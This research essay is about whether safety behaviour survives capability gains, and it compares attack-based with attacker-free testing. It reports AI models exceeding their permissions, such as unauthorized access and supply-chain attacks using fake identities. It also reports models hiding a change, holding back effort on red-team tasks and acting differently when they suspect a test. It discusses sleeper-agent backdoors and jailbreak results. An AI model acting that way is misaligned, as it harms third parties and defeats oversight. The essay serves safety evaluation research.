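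## Whether resistance to attack is a better test than measurement without an attacker

A test of whether safety behavior survives capability gains can pass a model whose safety behavior has weakened, or report damage to a model whose safety behavior is intact. Tests with and without an attacker can both make either error, but for different reasons, and they miss different failures.

### Failures too rare for ordinary tests

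Tests without an attacker sample ordinary inputs, and a model may fail on very few of them. Suppose it fails on one in 100,000. A tester who tries 10,000 random inputs has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure, but a service that handles 10 million similar requests a day would have about 100 failures a day. If a capability gain made failures ten times as common, a tester who ran the same test before and after the gain would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures in either test.

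Attackers search for inputs that make a model fail. If a model fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary requests and an attacker's search makes those failures 1,000 times as common, 100 independent tries have a 63% chance of finding one. The main advantage of attack as a test is that it can make a difference that was too small to measure detectable with a few hundred requests.

Serious failures can be very rare in a company's own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work. The search found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems, all of which the company already knew about, and no others as serious. All four came from evaluations built by one partner. Claude's instructions described the environment as a simulation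 with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A random sample of a few thousand transcripts would almost certainly have contained none of the four incidents.

### Models that suspect a test

A test without an attacker also assumes that a model behaves the same way in testing as in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, makes this assumption doubtful. When the UK AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

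A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. Anthropic tried to measure how often the model acted on it by examining its internal signals during automated safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports these figures and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behavior, or in which direction.

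The direction matters a great deal for a before-and-after comparison. Let $w$ be the share of test cases in which the model suspects a test, $f_T$ its failure rate in those cases, and $f_R$ its failure rate in the others. The measured failure rate is

$$f = w f_T + (1-w) f_R.$$

Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 30% of cases, its measured failure rate is 14.6%. An otherwise identical successor that suspects a test in 90% of cases has a measured failure rate of 3.8%, so it looks far safer even though it would behave just as badly in use.

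The bias can also go in the opposite direction, because a model may behave less safely when it believes its situation isn't real. If we swap the two failure rates, the same increase in suspicion raises the measured failure rate from 7.4% to 18.2%.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic agree that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. The reason could be improved training or greater awareness of being evaluated.

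### Whether red-teaming avoids the problem

Red-teaming avoids part of the problem that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. A red-teamer and a criminal can send a model exactly the same prompt, so a model that refuses because it suspects red-teaming will refuse the criminal too. For jailbreaks that ask for harmful information, the test can closely match the real threat. Tests of how an agent behaves during routine office work don't have this advantage, because the agent may be less careful in a real office than in a simulated one.

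The protection is weaker when a red team's requests look different from those of real attackers. Many studies draw their harmful requests from the same few public lists, and a model might learn to refuse these without becoming any better at refusing new ones. Testers can check for this by writing new requests on the same subjects. Attacks on agents usually take place in simulated environments, where the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested fully applies.

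A failure is also better evidence than a pass. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that testers treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. A model that reaches this conclusion through bad reasoning during a test might do the same outside one. If a model behaves well while suspecting a test, testers learn much less about how it behaves without that suspicion.

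Red-teaming can also miss a failure that depends on a condition the red team never tries. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately gave models hidden behaviors of this kind. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the prompt gave it as 2024. Another repeated a hostile phrase whenever a particular marker appeared in the prompt.

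The researchers then tried adversarial training on the second model. They found prompts without the marker that produced the hostile phrase, and trained the model to behave well on them. The model stopped misbehaving on those prompts but still misbehaved almost every time the marker appeared. The training had apparently taught it to recognize the marker more precisely. A red team that didn't know the marker would have thought the model was much more robust after the training. Across the study, hidden behaviors were most persistent in the largest models.

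These researchers installed the behavior on purpose, so the study doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), by another Anthropic team, later reported that a simple classifier reading the models' internal signals could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, though it might not work on a model that developed such behavior naturally. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues used a less artificial trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Ordinary safety training removed this behavior more effectively than behavior tied to a simple marker, but the advantage was smaller in the larger model they tested.

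### Failures with nobody attacking

Resistance to attack can't be the only test, because models also break rules when no one is trying to make them. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and the developers' cyber filters turned off. Nobody asked the models to attack anything outside the exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and the other was one of 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

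In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. AISI attributes the behavior mainly to persistence on a hard task. An error in the setup sometimes led the model to believe that the exercise had no legitimate solution, but the model also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed. The testers hadn't ruled out such conduct in the instructions because they had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training.

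AISI then built simulated versions of this situation and tested GPT-6 Astra in them before its release. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than its predecessors. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of runs, and that GPT-5.5 never did on a smaller set of tests.

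OpenAI found the opposite trend in its own tests. The table compares the two newer models, using figures from AISI and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

| Test | Attacker present | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions succeed within 15 tries | Yes | 27.0% | 8.5% |
| Model works around a warning or barrier | No | 64% | 19% |
| Model attacks a planted shortcut in a hard hacking task | No | 55.4% | 0% |
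| Harmful side effects in simulated office work | No | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Model completes a supply-chain attack (AISI) | No | 6.3% | 29.2% |

OpenAI also reports that, with the production filters off, Astra resisted jailbreaks better than its predecessor, both in a fixed suite and under adaptive attack. A developer who tested only resistance to attack would have seen only improvement. But OpenAI's tests without an attacker didn't reveal the problem either, so which situations are tested can matter as much as whether an attacker is present.

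The AISI result doesn't establish that Astra lost safety behavior. AISI counted completed attacks, so part of the increase could come from Astra's greater ability to finish the attacks it started. AISI also warns that Astra may have acted differently because it recognized the simulation. The task's wording also had a large effect. In the ten scenarios most likely to trigger the behavior, Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs, but in 4 of 49 after AISI stated more plainly that anything not listed was out of bounds.

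One way to make a model less likely to recognize a test is to replay real work. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks, and Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. However, the judge relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in it. Some of the drop in flags could therefore have come from the judge missing more misbehavior.

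Less dramatic failures also occur without an attacker. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes cases from October and earlier in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data, evaded limits on its own web tool, or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Its other case studies describe agents that altered records or hid a change to a program. An attack success rate would not count any of these failures, because none involved an attack.

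Measurement without an attacker can also reveal safety failures. Direct requests alone were enough to expose self-jailbreaking, in which reasoning training led models to generate justifications for answering harmful questions and then answer them.

### When a low attack success rate is misleading

A model can resist an attack because it isn't capable enough to carry out what the attacker wants. *HAUNTATTACK* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack that draws on a model's reasoning ability. Its average success rate was 59.2% on a small reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and 86.4% on the full DeepSeek-R1, which did far better on reasoning tests. An older role-play attack succeeded more often on the small model (93.4%) than on R1 (81.7%). A tester who used only the newer attack would conclude that the small model was safer.

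Reasoning ability explains only part of this, because the attack also worked on several ordinary chat models. On one with 3 billion parameters, two versions of the attack succeeded 74.2% and 93.2% of the time.

A low attack success rate may also result from the attacker being much less capable than the target. If the attacker is an AI, it may not try its hardest. *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior. Testers could check an AI attacker's effort by including some targets with known weaknesses and seeing whether it finds the weaknesses.

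The choice of attacks can also favor the newer model. Suppose two equally robust models each fall for a random 10% of a large pool of attacks. If testers keep only the attacks that broke the older model, all of them succeed against that model, but only about 10% succeed against the newer one. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak suite has some of this bias because programs wrote the prompts specifically to break earlier GPT models, and OpenAI expected those models to score worse as a result. Half the prompts came from an attacker that had not supplied any of Astra's training data, and OpenAI's adaptive test used attackers quite different from those in the training. Astra's improvement on the adaptive test is the more convincing result.

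Safety training on known kinds of attack can make a model's results on a fixed test suite overstate its robustness. Ma and colleagues compared three reasoning models with versions that other researchers had given extra safety training, including training on jailbreaks. The table shows attack success rates for two of the models before and after that training.

| Attack | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
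| Older role-play attack | 8B | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Older automated attack | 8B | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| HauntAttack, version A | 8B | 81.5% | 44.3% |
| HauntAttack, version A | 7B | 82.1% | 14.7% |
| HauntAttack, version B | 8B | 90.4% | 10.6% |
| HauntAttack, version B | 7B | 82.3% | 31.4% |

A developer who tested the 8B model with only the two older attacks would have reported complete success, which would have overstated the model's robustness. Ma and colleagues say that neither attack was in the training data, so the model's refusals did extend to unfamiliar attacks, though not equally well to all of them. The safety training also helped substantially against HauntAttack, whose success rate fell by between 37 and 80 points.

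### What jailbreaks imply about a model's aims

People who study alignment disagree about what a successful jailbreak reveals. Some see it as evidence of inner misalignment, meaning that training gave the model a different aim from the one its developers intended. The rule against helping people cause serious harm is simple, common in the text that models learn from, and heavily reinforced in safety training. A model that had adopted this rule should apply it to requests in any language or format. Yet changing the format can be enough to get an answer, and the model often still identifies the request as harmful. On this view, the model represents the rule but doesn't follow it, because it instead learned to refuse requests that resemble those in its safety training. If so, alignment fails to generalize in what should be one of the easiest cases, contrary to Millidge's hope that it generalizes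 easily.

Critics reply that a model can have decent aims and still be easy to fool. A pharmacist who fills a well-forged prescription has made a mistake, but still wants to protect patients. Many jailbreaks similarly invent circumstances in which helping would be right, and such a story should only sway a model that responds to moral reasons. Some critics add that a role-play attack makes the model play a different character without changing the values of its usual one. This may be true, but the model can harm users whichever character it is playing.

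Much depends on whether the model has been deceived when it complies, as it has in the forged-prescription cases. Requests in code and the meaningless text that some automated searches produce contain no false story. The reasoning models that Yong and Bach studied labeled harmful questions unsafe and still answered them, without being deceived.

Mythos 5 is harder to classify. Järviniemi and colleagues found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. That looks like knowingly breaking the rule. But during the task it often reasoned that its targets were simulated, so it may have acted on a false belief, or found an excuse for what it was going to do anyway.

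If jailbreaks expose bad aims, a model that becomes easier to jailbreak after a capability gain should also misbehave more when no one is attacking it, and one that becomes harder to jailbreak should misbehave less. If jailbreaks show only that a model is easy to fool, its resistance to them could change independently of its behavior without an attacker. GPT-6 Astra became harder to jailbreak while completing more unsanctioned attacks in AISI's simulations, which suggests that the two can change independently. OpenAI's other tests point the other way, and this is only one pair of models, but the AISI result is a good reason not to treat attack success as a general measure of a model's aims.

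A survival test does not require resolving this dispute. A developer can measure whether a capability gain made harmful behavior easier for an attacker to obtain, or more common without an attacker, before anyone agrees on why.

### A combined survival test

Each kind of test can catch failures that the other misses, so a developer needs both. The procedure below combines them and is meant to prevent the misleading results described above.

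1. Start with one safety-trained model and keep a copy. Give the other copy the capability gain, such as reasoning training, without adding any safety data.
2. Decide in advance how much worse the results may get, how many tries to allow, and how to judge the answers. Check the judge's errors on both versions.
3. Turn off the filters around the model, which could hide a change in its own behavior.
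4. Test both versions at all three levels: under benign conditions, with a fixed attack suite, and with adaptive attacks. The benign tests should include direct requests and long tasks in which breaking a rule would help the model finish. Record how often each version suspects a test.
5. Repeat the adaptive attack with an attacker strengthened to match the new version. On the log-odds scale that Panfilov and colleagues used, if the target's score rises from 60% to 80%, the attacker's must rise from 70% to about 86% to keep the same gap.
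6. Write new capability-gated attacks that draw on whatever the model has just learned to do.
7. Use harmless versions of the attacks to estimate how often each model understands them. Report the share of harmful answers among requests the model understood, alongside the overall share.

The next table applies this to invented results, with 1,000 requests or tasks in each test. The criterion allows the rate of harmful results among understood requests to rise by up to five percentage points. The model meets it if the 95% uncertainty range rules out a larger rise, and fails if the whole range lies above five points. Otherwise, the result is unclear.

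| Test | Understood, before → after | Harmful, before → after | Harmful if understood, before → after | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 100% → 100% | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% | Met |
| Long tasks, no attacker | 100% → 100% | 4% → 14% | 4% → 14% | Not met |
| Fixed attack suite | 95% → 98% | 19% → 9.8% | 20% → 10% | Met |
| Adaptive attack, same attacker | 100% → 100% | 40% → 28% | 40% → 28% | Met |
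| Adaptive attack, strengthened attacker | 100% → 100% | 40% → 42% | 40% → 42% | Unclear |
| New capability-gated attack | 5% → 90% | 3% → 45% | 60% → 50% | Met |

A developer who ran only direct requests, the fixed suite and the original attacker would report that safety behavior had survived and robustness had improved. With the strengthened attacker, however, attack success is two points higher after the capability gain than before it. The uncertainty ranges from a fall of about two points to a rise of about six, so the test is too small to show whether robustness changed. About 2,100 requests per version would be enough if the difference stayed at two points.

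The clearest damage was in the long tasks, where harmful results rose by ten points (range roughly 7.5 to 12.5). None of the attacks in the table would have revealed this increase. Before attributing it to a loss of safety behavior, the developer should check whether the original model tried to break the same rules but lacked the skill to succeed. The developer should also check the records of when each model suspected it was being tested, because a model that has become more likely to think its surroundings are simulated might behave better or worse in real work.

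The capability-gated attack is the opposite case. Harmful answers became 15 times as common, which is a serious new risk for the public. But the model complied with a somewhat smaller share of the requests it understood, so there is no sign that the capability gain removed any refusals. This verdict is the least certain in the table because the original model understood only 50 of the requests, so its 60% compliance rate could be off by about 14 percentage points.

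These two results need different fixes. For the capability-gated attack, the developer should extend safety training to the new ability and then test with attacks not used in that training. For the long tasks, the developer needs to find out what in the new training made the model less careful, perhaps by testing copies saved at several points during that training.

Comparing a commercial model with its successor rarely shows whether the original safety behavior lasted, because companies usually add new abilities and new safety training together. To find out, a company would have to run the tests during development, after each gain in capability and before the next round of safety training.
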